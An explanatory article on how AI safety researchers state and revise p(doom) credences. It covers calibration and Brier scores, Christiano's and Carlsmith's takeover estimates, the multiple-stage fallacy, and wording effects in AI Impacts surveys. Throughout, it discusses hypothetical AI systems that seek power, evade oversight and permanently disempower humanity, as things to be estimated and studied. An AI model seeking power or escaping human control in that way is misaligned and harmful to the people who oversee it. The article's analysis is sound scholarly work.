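# Probabilities of doom, calibration and steelmanning: the informal rules of argument in AI safety

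## What are credences, calibration and steelmanning, and how did AI safety come to prize them?

Researchers in AI safety, the field that works on preventing catastrophes from advanced artificial intelligence, often attach probabilities to their beliefs, revise those probabilities in public, and try to answer the best case for a view they reject. Most of these habits come from the rationalist community, a loose network of people interested in reasoning well, whose main meeting place since 2009 has been the website LessWrong. The best-known of these probabilities is p(doom), a person's probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Speakers differ on the exact outcome and deadline they mean.

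Liron Shapira's 2025 podcast episode *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End* contains all of these habits. Shapira asked Liam Robins, then a mathematics student at George Washington University, for his p(doom), and Robins said about 3%. Robins was optimistic partly because he gave a 30% chance that a very intelligent machine would turn out to be good, while Shapira gave it 2%. Robins was unsure about moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, but he made the best case for it that he could. He argued that animals seem to follow immediate self-interest, early societies confined morality to the family or tribe, and later ones reached principles meant for everyone, so greater intelligence might bring still more agreement. Shapira repeated the argument back to him, then asked how a brain could detect a moral truth at all and pointed out that some psychopaths are clever. Robins conceded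 that someone could plausibly argue him down from 30% to 20% or even 15%. By the end he had also weakened three other adjustments that had kept his p(doom) low, and it had risen to 8%.

### Credences and how to revise them

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. Robins's 3% is a credence, which differs from a probability worked out by counting cases. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay critical of p(doom), opens with John Graunt, a London merchant who in 1662 used parish death records to work out that roughly 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could repeat the calculation. Nobody can do this for human extinction because, as the explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* notes, there are no past cases to count.

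Frequentist statisticians define probability as long-run frequency, so on their view Robins's 3% has no clear meaning. Bayesians also assign probabilities to single events, as measures of what a person has reason to expect. Robins (2026) sides with the Bayesians in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* and applies their view to extinction as well.

A credence can be made more concrete by turning it into betting odds. When Robins mentioned a gut feeling of 5%, Shapira pointed out that this meant 19 to 1 on survival, and that someone 19-to-1 sure of staying put for a few years could sensibly buy a house. (The analogy has a limit: nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out.)

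Odds also make it easy to revise a credence. The rule, a form of Bayes' theorem, is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose someone has a credence of 10% in a claim, which is odds of 1:9, and then sees evidence that is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Multiplying the odds by 2 gives 2:9, which is a credence of 2/(2 + 9), or about 18%.

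Counting cases gives the same answer. If 10 out of 100 claims are true, and the evidence turns up for 80% of the true ones and 40% of the false ones, then it turns up for 8 true claims and 36 false ones. So 8 of the 44 claims with the evidence are true, or about 18%.

Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change your credence. On the podcast, Robins took some comfort from the failure of earlier predictions of doom. Shapira asked him to imagine one world in which humanity dies out in 2027 and another in which it survives for a very long time. Until 2027, people in both worlds would observe that humanity had never gone extinct. Robins conceded that his argument was "not properly Bayesian reasoning", though he kept a weaker version of it.

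Neither man got all the arithmetic right. Robins had started from 38% and multiplied by 0.75, 0.2 and 0.6, which gives about 3.4%. He called these multipliers Bayes factors, or likelihood ratios, but those should multiply the odds, and he had multiplied the probability. Applied to the odds, his original factors give about 5%, and the revised ones (0.8, 0.4 and 0.7) give about 12%, not the 8% he announced. Shapira compared the move from 3% to 8% with a jump from 50% to more than 90%. The first change multiplies the odds by about 2.8, which would take 50% only to 74%. These are small errors for a live conversation, but Robins had published his original estimate as 3.38%, and the decimals carried no information.

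### Calibration

The usual test of whether a person's credences deserve trust is calibration, which is how well their stated probabilities match outcomes. When a well-calibrated person gives many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen.

Calibration alone is a weak test. A useful forecaster also needs discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that do not. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, reflects both. It is the average squared difference between each forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so a lower score is better. The table shows three invented forecasters predicting rain on the same ten days.

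| Day | Rain? | Ana | Squared gap | Ben | Squared gap | Cara | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 50% | 0.25 | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 50% | 0.25 | 100% | 0 |
| 3 | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 50% | 0.25 | 100% | 0 |
| 4 | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 50% | 0.25 | 100% | 0 |
| 5 | No | 80% | 0.64 | 50% | 0.25 | 100% | 1 |
| 6 | Yes | 20% | 0.64 | 50% | 0.25 | 0% | 1 |
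| 7 | No | 20% | 0.04 | 50% | 0.25 | 0% | 0 |
| 8 | No | 20% | 0.04 | 50% | 0.25 | 0% | 0 |
| 9 | No | 20% | 0.04 | 50% | 0.25 | 0% | 0 |
| 10 | No | 20% | 0.04 | 50% | 0.25 | 0% | 0 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.16** | | **0.25** | | **0.20** |

It rained on half the days. Ben knows this base rate, so he gives a 50% chance of rain every morning. That makes him perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Ana is just as well calibrated, since it rained on four of the five days she gave 80% and one of the five she gave 20%, but she can also tell the days when rain is likely from the days when it isn't. Cara sorts the days exactly as Ana does but is overconfident, which worsens her score by 0.04.

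The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that a Brier score equals miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus a term that depends only on the base rate. That last term is 0.25 for all three people here. Ana's score is 0 − 0.09 + 0.25, Cara's is 0.04 − 0.09 + 0.25, and Ben's is 0 − 0 + 0.25.

Two other properties of the Brier score matter for arguments about AI. First, a forecaster who wants the lowest expected score does best by stating her real credence. If she believes *q* and says *p*, she expects a score of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* = *q*, so she gains nothing by exaggerating. Second, scores are comparable only on the same questions, because forecasts of rare events can score well without any skill. Someone who always says 5% about events that happen 5% of the time scores 0.0475, far better than Ana, without knowing anything about which events will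 occur.

Calibration is also a property of a set of forecasts, so Robins's 3% cannot be well or badly calibrated on its own. He could still draw on people with a scored record, and he made one of his downward adjustments because of the low estimates of superforecasters, who are selected for unusual accuracy in forecasting tournaments.

### Steelmanning

Steelmanning is answering the strongest version of an opposing argument, even if the opponent never stated it. It is the opposite of attacking a straw man, which means refuting a weak version. Robins's case for moral realism was a small example. In another, Shapira found the flaw in Robins's argument from past predictions, then looked for a better way to make the argument himself. His version was that people wake up alive every day and are rarely sure they will die tomorrow. He answered that this reasoning would not help someone due to be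 hanged the next day.

Steelmanning fits with credences because someone who has heard only bad arguments for a view has learned little about how likely it is to be true. Bad arguments exist for true and false views alike. But a steelman is still made by someone who doesn't hold the view. Before permanently lowering his 30%, Robins wanted to talk to someone who really believed that intelligence brings goodness, to see whether they argued it better. A stricter exercise, the Ideological Turing Test, requires people to state a view they reject so well that its holders mistake the statement for one of their own. Rationalists themselves disagree about whether steelmanning is a good habit.

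### From weather forecasts to AI risk

These practices began outside AI. Meteorologists were scoring probability forecasts decades before LessWrong existed. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent some twenty years collecting and scoring the predictions of political experts, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He then co-led the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency launched in 2011. The word "superforecaster" comes from that project. Tetlock's work gave people who already liked stating probabilities evidence to cite, and gave outsiders a standard for judging them.

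The link with AI came through particular people, above all Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2006 was at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an early organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006) discusses the errors people make when they think about global disasters. His essays on reasoning became the core of LessWrong, so readers who came for advice on thinking clearly also met his argument about AI there. There is also a practical reason for the pairing. Engineers can learn that a theory is wrong when a bridge falls, but a mistaken theory of extinction may not be corrected in time, so people who worry about extinction have reason to care how they reason before the evidence is in.

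The Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit in Berkeley, turned some of this into training. In its calibration exercises, people answered factual questions, said how sure they were of each answer, and compared their confidence with their results. Writers on LessWrong and nearby blogs began opening posts with an "epistemic status", a line or two on how confident they are and how much work they put into the piece. *Stop talking about p(doom)* (King, 2024) has one, even though it argues against using p(doom), a number popular among rationalists.

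The fullest written statement of the ideal came from the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grantmaker in AI safety now called Coefficient Giving. Muehlhauser (2017) explained what the organization meant by "reasoning transparency", which aims to help readers decide how to update their views in response to what they read. Muehlhauser advised writers to open with their main conclusions, show which considerations matter most, and indicate how confident they are in each major claim and what supports it.

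The advice is less strict about numbers than the culture around p(doom) might suggest. Muehlhauser accepts words such as "plausible" and "likely" for minor points. He keeps probabilities for claims that justify the effort, partly because readers interpret such words differently. One example he recommends is an Open Philanthropy statement that gives transformative AI within twenty years a probability of "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness". The second figure shows how far the first might fall. Elsewhere he quotes his own estimates of which animals are conscious, with his warning that he had little reason to think them well calibrated.

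Muehlhauser also thought that transparency could go too far. He described a charity review with 125 endnotes as more than most analysts should attempt, and Open Philanthropy's *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* said that near-comprehensive disclosure was not an appropriate goal for the organisation. Still, when a major funder describes the writing it values, people who hope for its money have a reason to write that way. Coefficient Giving lists Muehlhauser as its managing director for AI governance and policy.

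The term p(doom) is usually attributed to Tim Tyler, who used it in a LessWrong comment in May 2009. Tyler was wondering why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom), and he suspected that some of them simply wanted attention. L'Express, a French-language newspaper in Canada, repeats a 2023 *New York Times* account that traces the term to a Boston programmer in 2009.

For over a decade the term was shorthand among rationalists and AI researchers. It reached a wider public in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two leading machine learning researchers, began warning about the dangers of AI. In September 2026 an estimate of 10% within ten years set off a public argument. L'Express credits it to Jacob Coxon, a former employee of the AI company Anthropic, though other accounts attribute a similar estimate to Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work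 there.

### Who enforces the rules

Science has rules of openness too, such as those requiring researchers to include a methods section, declare conflicts of interest and register studies in advance. A journal can refuse a paper that breaks them. No journal or professional code requires an AI safety researcher to state a credence or steelman anyone. Stating credences and steelmanning are informal norms that people maintain through praise and criticism.

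Both can be heard on Shapira's podcast. Robins said he had once put the chance that AI would be aligned with human goals by default at 40%, but had cut it to 15% after reading research by Anthropic. "Good on you for updating," Shapira replied, and he later called Robins a strong rationalist in the making. Shapira also described a "sane zone" for p(doom), from 10% to 90%, and said he would strongly suspect anyone at 4% of being dumb. When Robins arrived at 8%, Shapira counted him as inside the zone, allowing for a margin of error.

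Shapira was approving of a conclusion as well as a method. His own p(doom) was 50%, and the changes of mind he applauded had all moved Robins closer to his view, so we can't tell from the episode how he would have greeted a well-argued move from 8% to 3%. King calls p(doom) a shibboleth, a word that marks the speaker as one of the group. Researchers who study AI safety as a community, including Ahmed (2023) in *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture*, have also taken an interest in shared habits of this kind.

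Plenty of people in AI safety do not argue this way. Some publish ordinary technical papers, and Muehlhauser observed that scientists often say little in their papers about how confident they are. Others give a range so wide that it commits them to almost nothing. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has put his p(doom) at 10–90%. Yudkowsky, whom L'Express credits with popularising the term, now advises against using it, as the LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on Don't use p(doom)* records. People can reject the term and still use probabilities. King wants people to get used to them on harmless subjects first, by saying "60% I'll go to the party tonight" instead of "I'll probably go", and recommends plain words like "risky" for the general public.

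## What does a stated probability of doom refer to, and how is it worked out?

People often asked Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, how likely a really bad outcome from AI was. In April 2023 he replied with a list of probabilities, because he thought different versions of the question had different answers. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*, a post that turns his list into diagrams, reproduces the numbers below. "Powerful AI" means AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

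| Outcome | Probability | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over | 22% | 15% by systems that humans build; 7% later, by smarter systems that AI builds |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover; 9% for other reasons, such as a more destructive war |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover; 9% mass death without a takeover; 15% other lasting mistakes, such as a permanent dystopia |

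The first two rows both include the 11% for deaths caused by a takeover, so the chance of a takeover, mass death or both is 22 + 20 − 11 = 31%. The 15% for other lasting mistakes brings the total to 46%. In roughly half of the takeovers Christiano had in mind, most people survive.

If doom means existential catastrophe, Christiano's p(doom) was about 46%. If it means extinction, it was below 20%, because he was counting futures in which more than half of humanity dies, some of which leave survivors. Al-Sibai's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* took its headline figure from a podcast on which Christiano gave a 10–20% chance of a takeover with many or most humans dead. Another headline put his chance of "doom" at 50%. Both headline figures are close to figures on his list, but they refer to different events.

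### Outcome, deadline and condition

People define doom differently. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, include extinction, near-extinction and loss of autonomy, in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. They exclude loss of control, in which AI systems hold political power but allow people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. Christiano's takeover figure would presumably include that future. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a disaster catastrophic, but not existential, when it affects about a tenth of the world's population and humanity can eventually recover, so a plague that killed 800 million people might not count as doom.

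The deadline matters just as much. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, say the term typically refers to human extinction within the 21st century. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses a deadline of 2070, and Christiano mostly uses ten years after powerful AI arrives, whenever that is. Cappelen and his co-authors consider a few thousand years. A constant risk of 0.1% a year, for example, would add up to about 5% over fifty years and 86% over two thousand.

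Then there is the question of what the speaker takes for granted. Growiec and Prettner distinguish p(doom) from p(doom | TAI), the probability of doom given that transformative AI arrives, by which they mean AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. Leaving aside doom from weaker systems, the two are related by

p(doom) = p(TAI) × p(doom | TAI)

Someone who thinks transformative AI (TAI) has a 20% chance of arriving this century, and a 50% chance of killing everyone if it does, has a p(doom) of 10%. Someone who is certain TAI will arrive this century and thinks it has a 10% chance of killing everyone has the same p(doom), even though the two disagree about how likely TAI is to arrive and how dangerous it would be.

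An estimate may also assume that nobody tries to prevent the disaster. In his list, Christiano allowed for the efforts he expected people to make, and he gave a 15% chance of a takeover by human-built systems. When readers asked about a world without such efforts, he put the chance at about 50%. He thought it might reach 80–90% if the neglect went on indefinitely and nothing else went wrong first. He doubted, however, that "no effort" described a coherent possibility. A campaigner giving a warning could therefore quote 50% and a forecaster 15%, both as Christiano's estimate for the same event.

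### Overall judgement

Christiano reached most of his figures by judging each question as a whole and writing down the number that seemed right. He presented them as best guesses and said that only the 15% had much to do with his day job. He also said that he might give 50% one day and 33% or 66% on another without learning anything in between, and advised readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure.

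An overall judgement can include considerations that are hard to write down, such as other people's opinions. In 2024 Geoffrey Hinton gave more than 50% as his independent impression and 10–20% as his all-things-considered view. But when two people arrive at 5% and 50% this way, they can't tell from the numbers where they disagree. Splitting the question into parts is meant to help them find out, whether or not the resulting number is reliable.

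### Carlsmith's six steps

Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, published the best-known attempt to work out such a probability in April 2021. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. He broke the path from such systems to catastrophe into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones had happened.

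The last two columns of the table show what happens if the first five estimates are ten percentage points higher and the sixth is three points higher.

| By 2070 | Carlsmith's estimate | Running product | Higher estimate | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 75% | 75% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 68% |
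| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | 50% | 34% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 75% | 25% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 50% | 13% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | **5.1%** | 98% | **12%** |

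Carlsmith based these numbers on fairly specific doubts. At step 2, he allowed that collections of specialised systems might do the work without anything that plans in the relevant sense. He found step 3 hard to judge. He thought controlling a system's objectives looked difficult, but he expected testing to expose many problems before deployment and companies to worry about liability. At step 4, he expected smaller accidents to serve as warnings. At step 5, he pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far short of the end of human control. He said he had not thought about step 6 very much.

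A reader who thought Carlsmith's estimate at every step was slightly too low would more than double his 5% total, to about 12%. Lowering his estimates by the same amounts gives about 1.8%, so two people who never differ by more than twenty points at any step can end up at 2% and 12%. Carlsmith's own low and high values gave totals from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He also thought 5% was slightly too low, because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe without every premise being true, and he would have added a percentage point or two for that.

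In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he didn't say which steps had changed. Earlier arrival of the technology cannot account for all of the increase, because setting step 1 to 100% raises the product only to 7.9%. He must also have become more worried about a later step, or about scenarios outside the list.

All this predates ChatGPT, and step 1 is the most out of date. The forecasts for TAI that Growiec and Prettner collected in April 2026 run from 2027 to 2047, well before Carlsmith's deadline. The later steps are still in dispute. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines the claim that agents with many different goals would find power useful and so try to get it, and concludes that the leading defences do not establish a version strong enough to support an argument like Carlsmith's. Cutting step 3 to 10% in response would lower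 the final probability to 1.3%, though the multiplication cannot show whether that cut is justified.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks people should not make estimates this way. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site he helped found, explains his objection using a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, and so about a 2% chance overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave Trump 75%.

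Unlikely events sometimes happen, so Trump's success does not show that 2% was wrong. Yudkowsky objects to how the later stages were estimated. Anyone who had watched Trump get through the first four stages should have concluded that he was a stronger candidate than he had looked in August, and a forecaster has to imagine knowing this before estimating the probability of stage five.

The error can be large. Suppose a candidate in a simplified six-stage contest is either strong, with a 90% chance of winning each stage, or weak, with a 10% chance, and we think the two equally likely. Before the contest, we would give him a 50% chance of winning any one stage, and multiplying six of those gives 1.6%. But a strong candidate wins all six stages 53% of the time and a weak one almost never does, so the real chance is about 27%. Each win is evidence that he is strong, so the right figures to multiply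 are 50% for the first stage, 82% for the second, 89% for the third and about 90% for each of the rest.

Yudkowsky also complains that forecasters tend to forget that there may be several ways to reach an outcome and that some of the listed stages may be unnecessary. He says they are also reluctant to give any stage 95%, so a sceptic can push the total towards zero by adding stages. Someone who gives every stage 50% will get 1.6% from any six-stage argument. Yudkowsky concluded that the method was doomed and that nobody should use it.

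The probability that several things all happen is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. This rule is a theorem, but the inputs can be badly chosen. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Jeff Kaufman defended his estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Yudkowsky had called the estimate a ridiculous example of the fallacy. Kaufman replied that he had used conditional probabilities and could see only one plausible route to revival. He had also wanted cryonics to work, so he had no reason to pile up obstacles. He conceded that, when estimating a later step, it is hard to imagine having really seen the earlier ones succeed.

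Kaufman also noted that businesses routinely estimate the share of people who will complete a process by multiplying the shares who complete each step, and that this works better than guessing the total. But a business can usually look up how many people completed each step last month, and Carlsmith had no such data. Kaufman's stronger argument was that two supposed failures were too few to judge the method by, and he asked readers for more examples.

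Carlsmith tried to meet this objection by making his probabilities conditional and writing a second version with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which also comes to about 5%. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because he deliberately made the two versions match and was used to thinking in six steps. His better point was that guessing the total directly does not avoid the problem. If the catastrophe requires six things to happen, a person who guesses 30% has made assumptions about all six without stating them.

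In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland thought that Carlsmith's framing also pushed estimates down. Carlsmith asks what must go wrong for humanity to meet disaster, when he could ask what must go right for humanity to reach a state in which disaster is very unlikely. Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky, had made a similar complaint, that people should think of doom as having many possible causes. But *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that listing many causes introduces its own bias. Someone who lists ten independent routes to disaster and gives each a modest-looking 5% probability arrives at a 40% chance of disaster.

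### Averaging uncertain inputs

Carlsmith's six numbers were guesses, so one might replace each with a range. He did this roughly, by drawing values at random between low and high estimates, which narrowed his 1–40% range a little. The pseudonymous writer Froolow took the idea much further in *Dissolving AI Risk*, an essay entered for a 2022 prize. Froolow collected other people's estimates for the steps of an argument like Carlsmith's and combined them in many different ways to produce a large set of synthetic forecasts of the risk. About a third of these were below 1%, and 7.6% were above 35%. Froolow's headline figure was 1.6%, but the ordinary average of the same forecasts is 9.65%.

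The 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds. It is so much lower because a geometric mean depends on ratios, so very low forecasts reduce it sharply. For example, forecasts of 1% and 49% have an arithmetic mean of 25%. Their odds are 1:99 and 49:51, or about 0.010 and 0.961. The square root of the product of these odds is 0.099, which corresponds to a probability of about 9%. If the 1% forecast becomes 0.1%, the geometric mean falls from 9% to 3%, while the arithmetic mean falls only from 25% to 24.6%.

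A critic of the essay used these two numbers to show why the choice matters. Suppose a coin toss decides whether you play a game that you win 1% of the time or one that you win 49% of the time. If you do this repeatedly, you will win 25% of your games, so a bet that pays $80 when you win and costs $20 when you lose will earn you $5 a game on average. If you had put your chances at 9%, you would have turned the bet down.

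So someone who treats each forecast as a way the world might be should use the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean is easier to justify for pooling several people's opinions on the same question, though forecasters argue about that too. Froolow's inputs were opinions, but Froolow treated their spread as a spread of possible worlds. Under that interpretation, the data imply a probability of about 10%, not 1.6%.

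Froolow defended the geometric mean only mildly, and cared more about the spread than about any average. An average may not describe any of the possible worlds. If most of them are fairly safe and a few are very dangerous, it could make sense to spend money finding out which kind we live in. But the spread depends on which uncertainties one separates out. An overall risk of 10% could mean that the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, or that it has a 10% chance of being 99.1% and a 90% chance of being 0.1%. Survey answers don't show which of these is right.

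### Starting from survival

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne begin with a two-premise argument: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. They then name four ways humanity might survive. The first premise could fail because the science proves too hard (technical plateau) or because governments ban the research (cultural plateau). The second could fail because the systems' goals keep them from destroying us (alignment) or because people can reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones (oversight).

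They picture the four as layers of Swiss cheese, each with holes. One layer that holds is enough to prevent doom, so p(doom) is the probability that the first layer fails, times the probability that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. If each of these probabilities is 50%, p(doom) is about 6%. If each is 80%, it is about 41%. To keep p(doom) below 1%, someone needs to be about 68% confident that each layer would hold even if the earlier ones had failed.

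Cappelen and colleagues argue that an optimist would have to be unreasonably confident in these stories to rule out any significant risk. It is debatable whether 68% is unreasonable, and they give reasons to doubt each layer. For instance, a ban would need the whole world to agree, even though every country could gain by continuing. Their approach makes optimists say what they expect will save us, but it does not avoid the multiple-stage fallacy, because it still multiplies a series of conditional guesses.

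In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, Dung replies that this method may overestimate the risk, because some futures without doom may not fit any of the four stories. His example is a world with many superhuman systems, often misaligned, that keep growing more powerful. Nothing has stopped their progress and their goals are not safe, so only the oversight story is left, and Dung doubts that it covers every such case. Carlsmith, by contrast, counted only one kind of path to catastrophe, so any path he left out makes his total too low.

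The two methods are even harder to compare because they cover different periods. Cappelen and colleagues rely on a much longer period than Carlsmith when they reply to Rory Svarc, a critic who defends the alignment story. They argue that over thousands of years, even nation states pose a serious risk of an extinction-level catastrophe. Their p(doom) could be far higher than Carlsmith's estimate for 2070 even if they agreed with him about how dangerous AI will be in this century.

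## How far do the estimates agree, and how much depends on the wording of the question?

Carlsmith and Christiano answered different questions, so their numbers are hard to compare. Researchers can ask everyone the same question in a survey. The longest-running series of surveys on AI risk comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, which questioned AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. It published the latest results only in September 2026, so the answers predate that month's public argument about p(doom).

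For the latest round of its survey, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, says 2,052 replied, about 10%. After AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents were left. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the six venues.

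The main question asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10%, and the mean was 18.3% because a minority gave very high numbers. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the lower quartile as 1% and the upper quartile as 25%. In odds, those are 1:99 and 1:3, so a person at the lower quartile would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 33 to reach the upper one. Up to half of the respondents gave answers outside that range.

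About three-quarters of the respondents gave at least 1%, and hardly anyone would call a 1% chance of losing humanity's future negligible. Hanania therefore goes a little far in concluding that the field cannot agree on anything, although this assumes that respondents who wrote 1% meant it literally.

### Four versions of the question

The 2023 survey best shows how much the wording matters. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported answers from 2,778 researchers, 15% of those reached. Each respondent got one of three questions about extinction or disempowerment, chosen at random. Nearly all also answered a question about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They had to assume that such machines would exist one day and divide 100% probability among five long-run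 outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad.

| What the 2023 respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| High-level machine intelligence turns out "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

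The medians in the first and third rows are inconsistent. If people lose control of an AI system and it kills everyone, then AI advances have caused human extinction, so the event in the third row can't be more probable than the event in the first. Yet its median was twice as high. The survey assigned these questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar opinions, and the 2022 survey had already produced the same medians, 5% and 10%. A likely explanation is that the third question mentions a way for the disaster to happen, which makes the disaster easier to imagine.

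The mean in the fourth row, by contrast, is oddly low at 9%. Respondents were asked to suppose that the machines exist, which should raise the estimate, and "extremely bad" covers more than extinction and disempowerment. Yet largely the same people averaged 14% to 19% on the other questions. Perhaps having to assign probabilities to four other outcomes reminded them how much else could happen.

A larger survey would not remove these differences, because it would reduce random error but not the error introduced by the question, which affects everyone who reads it. The mean in the first row has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, so another sample of the same size from the same population would probably have a mean within a point or so of 16.2%. Changing the question moved the mean by as much as seven points.

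Medians can also exaggerate small differences in opinion, because people favor round numbers. If few respondents choose anything between 5% and 10%, the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of them answer 10% or more. Across the three extinction questions in 2023, the share answering 10% or more ranged from 41.2% to 51.4%, so a shift in the answers of about one in ten respondents was enough to double the median.

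Whether researchers' fears appear to have risen or fallen also depends on the question and the statistic. Between 2023 and 2024, the median answer to the general question rose from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median answer to the question about extremely bad outcomes was already 5% in 2016. The mean answer to that question fell from 14% to 9% between 2022 and 2023.

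Wording has an even larger effect on the dates that researchers give for powerful AI. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047, but did not give the same chance for every occupation until 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the second date should not be much later than the first. Grace and colleagues did not know what caused the gap, but suggested that thinking about particular jobs first, such as surgeon and truck driver, might have changed people's expectations. The gap had narrowed to 56 years by the 2024 round.

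This matters for any p(doom) with a deadline, because how likely people think transformative AI is to arrive by that date depends heavily on whether they picture tasks or occupations.

### Who answered

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the roughly 20,000 researchers invited to take the survey in 2023, but he declined after reading the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports his objection that many of the questions took the viewpoint of an "AI-doomer", and that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens human survival.

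If many sceptics did what Dietterich did, the published estimates are too high. A reader who commented on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected as much. Researchers who were not worried about AI might never have opened the survey, and with a response rate of 15%, their absence could have changed the results substantially.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answered such criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation to the 2023 survey described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and the survey offered respondents $50, partly to attract people with no special interest in the subject. Half of them saw questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation, before any question mentioned extinction. About 95% of those who answered anything reached the end, so hardly anyone can have quit because of the extinction questions. Grace also looked at respondents who had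 thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Their median estimate was 5%, the same as everyone else's.

That comparison is good evidence that the 5% was not produced by a high turnout among people already worried about AI, but it is weaker evidence about sceptics who stayed away. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who did not want to take the survey why. Only twelve replied, and two of them mentioned consequences they expected such research to have, such as support for slowing AI down. Grace said this might mean that about 10% of non-respondents had stayed away because of their opinions, though she thought the true figure was lower.

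If 10% of the non-respondents in 2023 were objectors who would all have answered below 5%, and everyone else resembled the people who replied, the objectors would make up 8.5% of those invited. Among actual respondents, 57.8% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among everyone invited, the share would be 0.915 × 57.8%, or about 53%, so the median would still be at least 5%. Grace's defence holds, but not by much. If objectors made up 16% of the non-respondents, the share would drop to just under half, and twelve replies are too few to distinguish 10% from 16%.

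Other biases probably lowered the estimates. People who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond, and those who did respond had higher median estimates of the chance of extinction or disempowerment.

Grace more readily concedes a different weakness, which is that the extinction questions include "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Some respondents wrote comments about outcomes other than extinction, and nobody knows how much of the 5% or 10% refers to everyone dying. Reporting the median researcher's answer as a chance of extinction therefore overstates what the researchers said.

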